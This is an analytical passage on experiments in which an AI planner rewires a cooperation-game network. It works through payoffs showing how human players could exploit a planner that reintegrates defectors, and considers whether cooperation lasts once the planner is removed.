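Suppose the planner in the earlier example rebuilds the network after every round. A core player that defects earns 22. The planner then moves it to the edge, where it cooperates with six cooperators and earns 6 before returning to the core. By alternating, the player averages 14 per round, compared with 9 for always cooperating and 12 for always defecting. Under complete separation, it would earn 22 and then lose 4 by cooperating among four defectors. Alternating would then average 9, less than the 11 it could earn by always cooperating,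 so reintegration is easier to exploit in this example.

McKee and colleagues' results provide little evidence about this risk. Each person took part in only one group, which left little time to discover such a strategy, and the planner had trained against simulated players who never changed how they responded. Remembering several rounds would help a planner recognise players who alternate.

### When the planner stops

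Neither experiment tested whether cooperation lasts after the planner or bots are removed. Shirado and Christakis's single bot moved to the edge of the network in later rounds, and they conclude that people came to maintain cooperative conditions by themselves, but the bot was still making offers.

A short test could easily miss a decline. If people met at random and followed the switching probabilities used above, cooperation would fall only from 80 to 74 per cent in the first five rounds. It would then fall faster, reaching about 50 per cent after 14 rounds. People might slow the decline by continuing to choose their own partners.

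The network a successful planner leaves behind could make this harder. Several of McKee and colleagues' groups ended with everyone tied to everyone else. As in other dense groups of cooperators, a member who starts to defect would earn far more than the rest. The others could cut their ties to the defector, but each would have to do so without the planner's advice.
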